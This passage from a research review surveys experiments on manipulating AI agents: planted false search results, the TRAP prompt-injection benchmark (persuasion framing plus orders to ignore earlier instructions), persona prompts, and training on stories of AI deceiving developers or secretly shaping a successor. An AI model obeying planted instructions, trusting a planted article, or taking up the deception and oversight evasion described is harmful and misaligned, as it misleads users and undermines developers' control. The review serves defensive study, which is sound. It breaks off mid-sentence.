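| Prompt assigns disbelief | 250 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Agents that had read a persuasive sentence searched somewhat more and took 96 seconds on average. That was 56 per cent longer than agents that had a neutral exchange of similar length (61 seconds), but only 15 per cent longer than agents that had neither (83 seconds). Most of the 56 per cent gap arose because the neutral exchange made agents faster, and the reason for that isn't clear from the experiment.

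The agent behaved much the same in the 491 runs where it changed its opinion as in the 259 where it didn't, so the exchange itself is a more likely cause of the extra searching than the new opinion. If the new opinion had been the cause, the unpersuaded agents should have behaved like the ones that read no argument.

Two smaller comparisons do show a difference in the number of searches, but in opposite directions. Among runs that used an appeal to evidence, persuaded agents made 5.3 searches and unpersuaded ones 3.3. When the researchers replaced the policy claims with moral questions about jumping a queue, persuaded agents made 5.3 searches and unpersuaded ones 7.2. Persuaded agents may already have differed from the others before the argument, so neither result is good evidence that the new opinion changed how much they searched.

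The clearest effect came from a different procedure, in which the prompt stated the agent's belief just before the task. Agents assigned a belief made 27 per cent fewer searches and visited 17 per cent fewer pages than agents assigned a neutral stance. But the prompt also included an instruction for agents to act in line with the belief and let it influence their judgement, and that instruction may explain the result. The prompt that assigned disbelief contained a similar instruction, though, and those agents behaved like the neutral ones, which counts against this explanation.

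The result also depends on which agents the believers are compared with. The believers made 3.2 searches, fewer than the 4.3 made by agents assigned a neutral stance but more than the 2.5 made by agents given no persuasion or assigned opinion. It is therefore hard to conclude that believing something makes an agent less thorough.

A model graded the final reports on a scale of 1 to 5. Compared with reports by agents that faced no persuasion, it scored reports by persuaded agents 0.2 points lower and reports by agents that resisted persuasion 0.1 points lower. Overall, these experiments suggest that an attacker would do little damage to an agent's research on payroll software by arguing with it about tenure.

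### A false article at the top of the search results

False content about the task itself has a much larger effect. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested what research agents do when the first search result is wrong. They used GPT-5 to generate four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites, about invented laws, organisations and events that a model can't know from its training. To make sure of this, they removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly at least twice in four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

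Each search gives the agent the titles, snippets and site names of ten results, and the agent can open any of the articles. It can search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the attack condition, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first set of results and leave the true articles available.

In one example, the maximum fine under an invented law is $2.5 million, and at least four articles on different sites give that figure. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist, and dismisses the lower figure as a widely repeated error from an early draft of the law. Because of this framing, an agent that later finds the true figure has already read a reason to disregard it.

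The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows the drop as a share of the original score.

| Model | Normal search | False article first | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 | 72 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 | 65 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 | 86 |

The agents hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question under normal conditions and 6.61 with the article, even though the prompt told it to be sceptical and compare sources. All four models also remained confident in their wrong answers. In one run, GPT-4o made a single search, opened the planted article and gave its figure with 90 per cent confidence.

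Reading more articles might not have prevented the error. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. We can't tell from the average number of tool calls whether the agent noticed the contradiction in those runs. It may have noticed and then accepted the planted article's explanation.

People using the same search tool also answered 50 of the questions. They got 98 per cent right normally and 93 per cent right with the false article, so the questions were answerable. But under Shah and Ozgur's protocol, people answer each question in both conditions, with other questions in between, so some may have remembered an earlier answer. Shah and Ozgur present the result as a check that the task is possible, not as a comparison of humans and models.

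The experiment also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the article's position. Agents may trust whatever comes first, just as GPT-4.1 tended to use the first of two identical tools. The researchers could test this by moving the same article to fifth place or putting a harmless article at the top. Shah and Ozgur call the influence of position a hypothesis and say it needs such a test.

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost nothing correctly even without an attack, on questions that people found easy. This suggests that something about the set-up is unusually hard for models, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-5's score fell by 47 points when only one article changed. All six models came from OpenAI, and the newest was released in August 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current research agents.

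### Persuasion combined with planted instructions

Some attackers want the agent to do something the user never asked for. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on clones of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The benchmark, TRAP, first appeared in December 2025 and then at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

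The researchers give the agent an everyday task, such as reporting the details of a calendar event. They use a field that an outsider could fill in, such as the event's location, for a message urging the agent to click a button or link. One message is made to look like an administrator's notice about terms that the agent must accept. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks and lands on the attacker's site.

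Every passage combines one of psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five known methods of manipulating language models. One method is to supply ready-made reasoning steps, and another is to order the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With 18 tasks, this gives 630 attacks on each model.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
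|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 17 |

Across all six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks succeeded, or 25 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower attack success rate than most, but it also completed only about a fifth of the ordinary tasks. An attack counts as failed whether the agent reads the planted passage and ignores it or gets lost before reaching the planted button. In another 639 runs, agents encountered the planted text and then ran out of steps, so some attacks that didn't get a click may still have disrupted the user's task.

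Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of all successful attacks. Because every principle appeared in 540 runs, the shares convert into success rates:

- social proof (others have done it): 32 per cent
- consistency (this follows from what you have already done): 31 per cent
- reciprocity: 25 per cent
- scarcity: 24 per cent
- authority: 24 per cent
- liking: 21 per cent
- unity (we belong together): 18 per cent

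These figures rank the principles against each other, but they don't show whether any of them helped. TRAP always combines persuasion with an instruction and a manipulation method, and never makes the same request in neutral language, so it can't isolate the effect of framing. Social proof may have made agents more willing to click, or the appeal to unity may have made them less willing.

One of its smaller experiments tested the effect of wording more directly. The researchers took passages for two tasks and changed at most a fifth of the wording to refer to the task. For example, a passage about gaining access to "the content" became one about "the meeting details". The attacks' average success rate rose from 3 to 19 per cent on the calendar site and from 7 to 17 per cent on the food-delivery site. Both versions asked for the same click, so the difference is due to wording. But each average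 is based on only 210 runs, and the effect varied by model and site. With DeepSeek-R1, the success rate rose from 9 to 43 per cent on the calendar site but fell slightly on the delivery site, and no version of the delivery attack worked on GPT-5.

Layout mattered even more than wording. In a matched test on the Gmail clone, attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 3.7 46 per cent of the time with a button and 6 per cent with a link. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 66 and 9 per cent. Placement had a similarly large effect on the LinkedIn clone. When the task was to find out where a candidate could work, passages in the candidate's "About" section succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent in a random post. Much of this gap probably arises because an agent looking for a candidate's details is more likely to read the profile than the post.

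Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model, also worked on another model 82.5 per cent of the time on average. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against the others only 39 per cent of the time. An attacker who finds an attack that works on GPT-5 can therefore expect it to work widely, and need not know which model a victim uses.

### What low rates for planted commands leave out

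GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate in TRAP, but in Shah and Ozgur's experiment one false article lowered its score by nearly three quarters. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare these results precisely.

In TRAP, the agent can recognise that something is wrong without knowing any facts about the world. The user asked for the details of a calendar event, and visiting an unknown site isn't part of that task. Checking for unrelated requests doesn't catch a false article about a legal penalty, because the article looks like what the agent was sent to find and contains no instructions. A model that treated every web page as information, and never as an instruction, would score zero on TRAP, the best possible result, but could still believe every false claim it read.

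The same limit applies to developers' published figures on robustness to planted commands. For example, OpenAI's results on attempts to extract private data are little evidence of whether ChatGPT would recommend a payroll vendor because of a boast. The experiments on persuasion between agents showed a similar gap, as agents resisted threats far better than deception.

A developer testing for slant would need to report a difference from a neutral control, as Cherep and colleagues did. A low attack success rate also doesn't show how often an agent meets an attack. If an agent meets one malicious command a month and such commands work 1 per cent of the time, the agent will probably go years without a failure. But promotional language is on nearly every commercial page, and even a small effect on each choice would add up across all the purchases agents make.

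### Defences around the agent

Besides training the model, developers can mark where each piece of text came from, make the agent compare independent sources, or restrict what it may do. TRAP didn't test any defences. Shah and Ozgur told their agents to be sceptical and cross-check, but this clearly wasn't enough. They did no runs without the instruction, so we can't tell how much it helped.

Labeling text with its origin should help most when the origin itself is a reason for suspicion. In TRAP, the planted passage sits in a field that any user can edit, and labeling it as a stranger's text might lead the agent to distrust a notice that claims to come from an administrator. It is uncertain how much weight the model would give the label, because Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can override its label. Shah and Ozgur's agents also saw the site's name next to every result, and they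 still treated the planted article as true. However, the sites were invented, so the agents could not judge them by reputation.

Origin labels are less effective against a seller's promotional claims. In Cherep and colleagues' experiment, the price, the rating and the words "best seller" all appear on the same shop page. Labelling that page as the seller's would be correct, but it wouldn't separate the facts the agent needs from the text meant to influence the agent.

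Comparing independent sources is well suited to countering Shah and Ozgur's attack. In the example of the fine, at least four sites give the true figure and one gives a false one, so a program that counted sites would choose the right figure. Shah and Ozgur suggest having the software enforce such checks instead of leaving them to the model, but they haven't tested this. An attacker could respond by planting the false figure on five sites, and the program would then have to tell independent sites from copies.

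Comparing sources helps against slant only if some of them have no stake in the outcome. If an agent compares ten payroll vendors' own pages, their boasts may partly cancel out, since a claim to be the best stands out less when every competitor makes it. The vendor with the most confident copy could still gain an advantage. Independent reviews and customers' complaints would help more, provided the agent looks for them. GPT-5's search behaviour in the Synthetic Web suggests that an agent may not do so unless forced to.

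Restricting an agent's actions works best when the attacker needs an unusual one. A browser that refused to leave the six cloned sites would have stopped every successful attack in TRAP, as the benchmark defines success. It would also prevent many legitimate tasks, and an attacker might then look for harmful actions within the permitted sites. The same restriction would not have helped in Cherep and colleagues' shop, where the whole task is to put a product in the cart. A spending limit or a request for confirmation would reduce the cost of a bad purchase, and a user who sees the alternatives might catch it, but neither would make the agent compare products more fairly. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, the harm is a wrong sentence in a report, so there is no action to block.

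For framing, changing what the agent sees when it decides seems more promising. One component could extract the price, rating, delivery cost and return policy from each page into a table, and a second could choose from the table without reading the sales text. The agent could also decide twice, once with the sales text and once without, and ask the user whenever the choice changes. Removing unverifiable comments protected code reviewers in a similar way.

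Both methods need a rule for what counts as promotion, and Cherep and colleagues' ten lines show that such a rule is hard to write. "Best seller" could be removed with little loss, but free shipping is both an inducement and a fact about the price, and a shopper would want to know that a product can't be returned. A fair test would therefore include useful lines as well as empty ones, and count both the good and the bad purchases the filter prevents.

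## Experiments with persona descriptions in the prompt

An attacker writing sales copy could describe the agent choosing between the goods as well as the goods themselves, for example by calling the agent reckless or saying that it trusts famous brands. In most experiments on this idea, researchers put a description such as "You are a lawyer" in the system prompt, not on a web page.

### Assigned characters in older models

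Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, told the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to speak exactly like one of 90 characters, including business leaders, dictators and "a bad person". Software scored the model's texts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). In one test, they asked, usually explicitly, for something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject, took five replies and kept the highest score. In another test, they had the model complete a phrase once.

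| Character | Asked to say something, worst of five replies | Completing a phrase, one reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Business leaders | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.42 |

ChatGPT playing a "bad person" scored nearly six times as high for toxicity as ChatGPT without a character. But the request already asked for abuse, and a character that was abusive in one reply out of five could score as high as one that was abusive every time. Much of the change was in whether the model complied. It answered 13 per cent of requests for toxic text without a character and 96 per cent as a bad person. ChatGPT playing a dictator was much milder when it only had to finish a phrase, so the effect of a description depended heavily on the request.

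A label can also change how well a model performs. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities based on race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions. When they asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it replied that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability, but when it had to answer as a physically disabled person, its accuracy was on average 33 per cent lower than as an able-bodied person. Refusals to answer made up 58 per cent of its errors.

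The instructions told the model to match the identity's knowledge or character, which encourages it to guess what such a person can do. However, the same instructions with "a human" as the identity did not measurably reduce accuracy, so the label must have caused the loss. The label doesn't mention mathematics or chemistry, but a stereotype associated with it affected the model's answers in these subjects. The persona theory predicts this kind of spillover into unmentioned behaviour.

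Gupta and colleagues report a significant drop in accuracy for 80 per cent of the identities in ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 per cent in GPT-4-Turbo. An identity was counted if accuracy fell significantly on even one of the 24 sets, which is a lenient criterion because each extra set adds another chance of a false positive. Chance can't explain the result for disability, though, because the two identities differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets.

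*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested whether assigning a model a role improves its answers, using 162 roles, mostly occupations and family or social relationships, and 2,410 factual questions. No role produced significantly better answers than using no role, and none had a significant effect on two of the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

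Choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy significantly, but methods for choosing it in advance often did no better than a random pick. Choosing afterwards in effect gives the model 162 attempts at each multiple-choice question, one for each role, so accuracy would rise even if the roles only added noise.

### Separating character from wording

A difference between the results for "a nurse" and for no role may come from the added text rather than from nursing. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested this by comparing 162 personas (a different list from Zheng's) with 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant". In all seven models, the personas produced more variation than the rewordings, whose results mostly stayed close to those without a persona. The character therefore had an effect beyond that of the added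 text.

The largest gap between the best and worst persona was 39 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The lowest score came from the persona "a person with fascism ideology". This low score may reflect accurate role-play, since a character who believes falsehoods should repeat them. Averaged over three sets of questions, the gap was 21 points for GPT-3.5 and less than 5 for GPT-4. These gaps compare the extremes of a long list, and a typical persona had a much smaller effect.

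Some effects make sense. On academic questions, for example, accuracy averaged across the models rose with the persona's level of education. Others seem arbitrary. Gemma 7B refused 29 per cent of prompts when given the persona of a "black person" and 3 per cent when given that of an "african-american person". The meanings of the words would not have let anyone predict that difference, and an attacker who relies on a label would have the same difficulty predicting its effect.

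Expert personas helped in narrow areas. The "psychologist" persona ranked first on psychology questions, ahead of the model without a persona, but only 56th across all subjects. *Principled Personas* (2025) similarly reports that expert personas often helped or did no harm, although they occasionally lowered performance. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models, so a description can impair a model's work without steering it toward any particular behaviour.

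### Seventeen characters on one model

Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built 17 characters on one underlying model, with the same tools, memory and chat interface. The characters differed only in their written descriptions, which were much like the persona file an operator might write for an agent.

All the characters correctly answered questions with checkable answers, such as one about the Great Wall of China, but some answers were more complete than others. When the researchers asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character described as an advanced physics student volunteered that the answer is different in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. The others mentioned this only when asked a follow-up question. A similar omission could matter in the payroll case, where an agent might accurately describe the product it recommends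 but never mention that the product can't handle staff in Canada.

Advice followed the same pattern. When a user asked about a coworker who was taking credit for their work, a sceptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct conversation and suggested nearly the same wording for it. The sceptical one also advised collecting evidence before going to a manager.

Brennan and Cheong describe these observations as illustrative. They asked each question once per character, all in one continuous conversation, and the characters often noticed that they were being tested. The factual questions were easy and left little room for accuracy to vary, so the result doesn't conflict with the accuracy losses that Gupta and colleagues found in older models. The result also doesn't show how long a character lasts. Brennan and Cheong expect characters that share a model to drift back towards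 its default manner, whereas *The Assistant Axis* describes drift away from the default.

Their second system is closer to an agent. Six research personas search an archive of about 6,900 documents. Each persona's description covers where to start, how to write a query, how to rank the results and what to neglect. For instance, a persona that traces networks of collaborators gives low priority to work by a single author, even when it is central to the topic. The researchers had first tried characters with distinctive voices, but realised that a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably run almost the same search. They give no figures for how much the retrieved documents differ between personas. If the design works, a persona description can change what an agent reads as well as how it writes.

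### One model reads another's self-description

Persona hyperstition concerns descriptions of the model itself, not of a lawyer or a dictator. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) asked whether a model can write a description of itself that leads another model to make the same choices as the first. This is similar to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code.

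Ten models from nine laboratories described their values, preferences and ways of making decisions in texts of roughly 100, 500 or 2,000 words. The researchers put each text in the prompts of other models and of a fresh copy of the model that wrote it. They then compared all the models' choices on 110 questions with two options each. One choice is between a headline with a memorable rounded figure and one with the exact, awkward figure. Another is between a nation that helps its own poorest citizens first and one that sends aid wherever the need is greatest. The models normally answered each question four times, twice with the options in each order.

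The score for similarity, which the researchers call fidelity, is

F = 1 − the average of JSD(p, q) over all questions,

where p is the share of the author's answers that pick the first option, and q is the receiver's share. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the two models always choose opposite options. If the author always picks the first option, the JSD is 0.14 when the receiver picks it three times in four, and 0.31 when the receiver picks it half the time. Two models that never varied their answers would have a fidelity of 0.89 if they disagreed on 12 of the 110 questions.

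A model that answers the questions again from a fresh start has a fidelity of 0.979 to its own earlier choices. Pairs of different models average about 0.89 with no description in the prompt. A perfect description could therefore raise a receiver's score by almost 0.09.

On average, the self-descriptions did not increase the similarity between authors and receivers. Receivers scored 0.878, 0.875 and 0.880 with the short, medium and long texts, compared with 0.892 without them. For every type of self-description tested in the system prompt, the upper bound on the average gain was below 0.01. With the medium texts, 10 of the 20 author-receiver pairings became significantly less alike and one became more alike.

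Several attempts to help the receivers also failed, on average, to bring them closer to the author. The researchers told authors that the text would serve as another system's prompt, and told receivers to answer exactly as the described entity would. They also had another model revise the description over five rounds, showing it where the receiver's choices went wrong.

The prompt could change the receivers' choices. When Babu and colleagues listed the author's answers to all 110 questions in it, the receivers scored 0.955 to 0.960. This shows that the scores had room to rise, but not whether a model can act on a general description.

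### Preferences written as a policy

To test general descriptions, the researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each. The "guardian" is cautious, defers to human oversight and prefers the familiar. The "pioneer" values autonomy and accepts risk for a large benefit. The "ledger" wants the greatest total welfare and treats its own survival as unimportant except where it helps others. None of the policies mentions any question from the test.

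A source model answered the questions with one of these policies in its system prompt. Giving another model the same policy raised its fidelity to the source's new choices by 0.198 on average. Giving other models a self-description that the source wrote while following the policy raised their fidelity by 0.185, so models can evidently adopt preferences from a page of prose. Ordinary self-descriptions, tested on the same receiving models and questions, changed fidelity by −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero.

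Part of the contrast comes from the starting points. The policies pushed the source models far from their normal choices, so receivers started at about 0.68 instead of 0.86 and had more room to improve. The starting points can't explain all of it, because the answer key still gained 0.097 from the higher one, while the ordinary descriptions gained nothing.

The policies also cover most of the questionnaire's subjects, including safety, moral concern, culture and the status of AI, and each ends with an instruction to choose the option that fits the outlook. A stranger's description might lack these advantages. The self-descriptions written under a policy may repeat much of its wording. It is therefore unclear how well a description would work if it only described a character and left the model to infer the choices.

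These results all concern single choices between A and B, made without tools and mostly without extended reasoning. The researchers also screened out models with unstable preferences, so the results provide little evidence about how a description affects such models. Llama 3.1 8B failed the screening because its majority choice changed on 78 per cent of questions when the options were swapped, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed too.

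### Influence without imitation

The table shows how much these texts differ in practice for one pair of models. It gives the fidelity of GLM-4.5-Air to DeepSeek-V3 before and after GLM received each text. In the last two rows, GLM has to match the choices DeepSeek made under the guardian policy, on about half of the questions.

| Text in GLM's prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ordinary self-description, about 500 words | 0.886 | 0.831 |
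| List of DeepSeek's answers | 0.886 | 0.960 |
| Guardian policy | 0.708 | 0.947 |
| DeepSeek's self-description under the guardian policy | 0.708 | 0.945 |

DeepSeek's ordinary description clearly influenced GLM, but it made GLM less like DeepSeek. A fresh copy of DeepSeek that read the description also moved away from its usual choices, from 0.985 to 0.929.

Across all 20 pairings, a medium-length self-description changed the probability of picking an option by an average of 12 percentage points. Unrelated prose of similar length changed it by 9 points, and repeating the questions changed it by 4. Only about a fifth of the movement was in the author's direction. The total movement was about 90% as large as the starting distance from the author's position, but because most of it was sideways, the final distance was about 20% greater.

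The receivers' choices also didn't reveal which model had written the self-description they read. Babu and colleagues compared two candidate authors and found that receivers had moved towards the true one in 46 of 96 comparisons, while guessing would be right in 48. Each receiver tended to respond to self-descriptions in its own way, regardless of which model had written them.

A model's own description lowered its fidelity to its usual choices about as much as another model's description did. Average fidelity fell from 0.979 to 0.918 with the model's own text of about 500 words and to 0.926 with another model's. It fell to 0.954 with a passage about ocean currents and to 0.943 with one about everyday scenes. Grok 4.3, which fell to 0.843 with its own description, accounts for part of the gap between self-descriptions and the ocean passage. The other nine models averaged 0.927 with their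 own descriptions and 0.952 with the ocean passage. The claims about identity may explain the remaining gap, but the self-descriptions also differed from the other passages in using the first person and sometimes in containing rules about what to refuse.

These scores compare the receiver with the author, not the text. If a self-description is wrong, a receiver that follows it perfectly will move away from the author. Low fidelity therefore doesn't mean the receivers ignored what they read, and interpreting it requires knowing how accurate such descriptions are.

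### How well models describe themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that models' predictions of their own behaviour aren't accurate, and that most of what they contain would fit any AI assistant. The study covers nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and runs three of the nine both with and without reasoning. It uses nine existing tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers measured how each model's behaviour varied across situations, for example from one academic subject to another, and then asked the model to predict its own rates.

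The table shows how well different predictions track a model's real behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the prediction rises and falls exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means it doesn't track the behaviour at all.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
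| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.04 partly reflects models' denial that they would give in, as well as their ignorance of how they would behave. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in to an objecting user 0 per cent of the time in every subject, and the researchers count a constant answer as a correlation of zero. The 0.35 is higher partly because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise in each. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so they contained almost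 nothing specific to the model that gave them.

Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about a generic agent. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower. The larger models were no better at describing themselves, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a small improvement. Training four models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so each model partly described how it had behaved before the training. This is a small looping effect of the kind Hacking described in people.

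Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but did not test, that models learn a common picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants. If they are right, a model asked about its character mostly repeats what people have written about systems like it. This would also help explain the results of The Quine Test, since a receiver can't learn from generic text which particular model to resemble.

But generic self-knowledge can't be the only reason, because Babu and colleagues also made descriptions from the author's recorded choices, which required no introspection, and these did no better. They also gave receivers a plain list of the author's choices on one half of the questionnaire and tested the receivers on the other half. The average change was −0.008, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.024.

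An earlier version of that list had seemed harmful, partly because it always put the chosen option first. Receivers learned to pick the first option, doing so 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent normally. Randomising the order removed this bias.

A model's ordinary preferences may not follow any rule simple enough to write on a page. Under the guardian policy they follow such a rule by design, which would make them much easier to describe. The experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it.

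### What a hostile description could do

An attacker only needs to shift the agent's choices in a useful direction, not to reproduce a real character faithfully. The policy experiment is the best evidence that a description can do this. Describing the agent as favouring long-established suppliers and distrusting newcomers could help one payroll vendor without naming it. Calling the agent "corrupt" would give it no reason to prefer one vendor to another. The label might make its choices more erratic, but erratic choices help a vendor's competitors as often as they help the vendor.

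Short labels can still be effective when they evoke a familiar stereotype. In 2023, the label "a bad person" made ChatGPT much more likely to produce abusive text. The effect seems to depend on whether the text, together with what the model associates with it, singles out a particular behaviour. Neither The Quine Test nor the 17-character study repeated the toxicity experiment, so they don't show whether such a label would have a similar effect on a current model.

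A reputation that changes a model's choices without making them resemble the reputation would add little to the feedback loop described earlier. A detailed reputation, repeated consistently, might work more like a policy that the model follows. To test this, researchers would have to score the model's behaviour against the claims in the text, which The Quine Test does only indirectly.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns how the text reached the model. All these experiments put the description in the prompt, usually the system prompt, which normally contains the operator's instructions. Babu and colleagues moved some texts to the user's message, where the answer key worked just as well and the ordinary self-descriptions still brought no average gain. They didn't test the policies there.

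None of these studies delivered a description through a web search, where the agent would encounter it as one stranger's remark among many while working on something else. A direct test would be to rewrite the guardian policy as an article about the agent, let the agent find it during an unrelated task and then ask it the same questions. Comparing the result with the gain of 0.198 would show how much of the effect remains without the operator's authority.

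## Experiments with descriptions of AI in the training data

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that text about badly behaved AI in a model's training data makes the model behave badly. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who build and use it, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Training data would be the slower route for a persona description to affect a model.

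Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. He argued that training a model to predict blog posts saying that powerful models will have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then get a large developer to try them.

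In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical". He noted that the misbehaviour that researchers find in models closely resembles what people had predicted online. The predictions may have helped cause the misbehaviour, they may simply have been correct, or researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for.

Early evidence suggested that descriptions of AI in training data can affect a model's behavior. Preliminary research at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about reward hacking made it hack rewards. The publication Transformer reports that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because the training data included published transcripts of that research. But it is hard to be sure of the cause without comparing the model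 to a version of Claude 4 trained without the transcripts.

### Four models with different training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made this kind of comparison with much smaller models, which they trained from scratch. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents in a shorter stage called midtraining.

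The four main models differ in what their training text contained about AI. The unfiltered model was trained on the ordinary mixture. For the filtered model, a program removed any document with a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "transformer", and any document that mentioned a robot or other intelligent machine together with a negative word such as "kills". This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with more of the remaining text. They made the filter broad on purpose, and it also removed harmless documents, such as a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics.

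For the other two models, the researchers kept the unfiltered text and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 per cent of it. Language models wrote these documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. In each document, an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in the documents used to train one model and the aligned action in those used to train the other, and the text explains why it avoided the alternative.

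The test consists of 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. This question is based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control. Turner worries about this kind of text. The researchers told the models that they were AI systems and asked every question in four formats, with the two actions in both orders.

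The synthetic data included matching documents for 2,671 of the questions, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, had none. Tice and colleagues held these back to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

### Results

The table shows the percentage of the time that each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final 1 billion tokens after it. The last column gives the results after all the models went through the same post-training, with a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

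| Training text | Matching questions | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Bad examples at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Good examples at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

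Adding good examples had a large effect, which extended to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training. The effect was larger than that of removing text about AI. Doing both brought little extra benefit after post-training, when a filtered model with good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 7 per cent of the time.

Bad examples had a much smaller effect when they were present throughout training. They raised the misalignment rate by 6 percentage points on matching questions and not at all on held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them had a misalignment rate of 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, and they cite similar findings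 about toxic text.

The same kind of documents about misaligned AI had a much larger effect when they were added late in training. In midtraining, they raised the rate to 67 per cent on matching questions and 60 per cent on held-out ones, and a gap of about 7 to 9 points remained after post-training. The models that saw them late were given only a tenth as many as the model that had them from the start. Text about misaligned AI can therefore have the effect Turner feared, but the timing seems to matter more than the amount. The final-stage result is less realistic because half of the text in that stage was synthetic, compared with about 1 per cent in midtraining.

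The researchers can't fully explain the difference. The model trained with bad examples throughout became much less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. This could be a quirk of a single run. Training each model costs about $35,000, so the researchers trained only one of each kind, and their error bars cover only differences between prompts, not between training runs.

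If text seen late in training also has more influence in larger models, an isolated blog post is less of a concern than a batch of documents that a developer selects for midtraining. The problem would also be easier to correct, since the developer could train an already pretrained model on good examples.

### What the multiple-choice questions measure

A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent on this test. The unfiltered model scored 45 per cent and the model that saw bad examples throughout scored 51 per cent. Both scores are close to chance, so the added documents may have removed a slight preference for the aligned action without creating a preference for the misaligned one. The models that saw bad examples late scored well above 50 per cent, so they did acquire a preference for the misaligned action.

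The unfiltered model was also the one most inclined to choose by position. Because the actions appear in both orders, a choice made by position counts as misaligned half the time, which pulls the score towards 50. Suppose a model always picks the first option on a fifth of the questions and otherwise behaves like the filtered model. Its score would be

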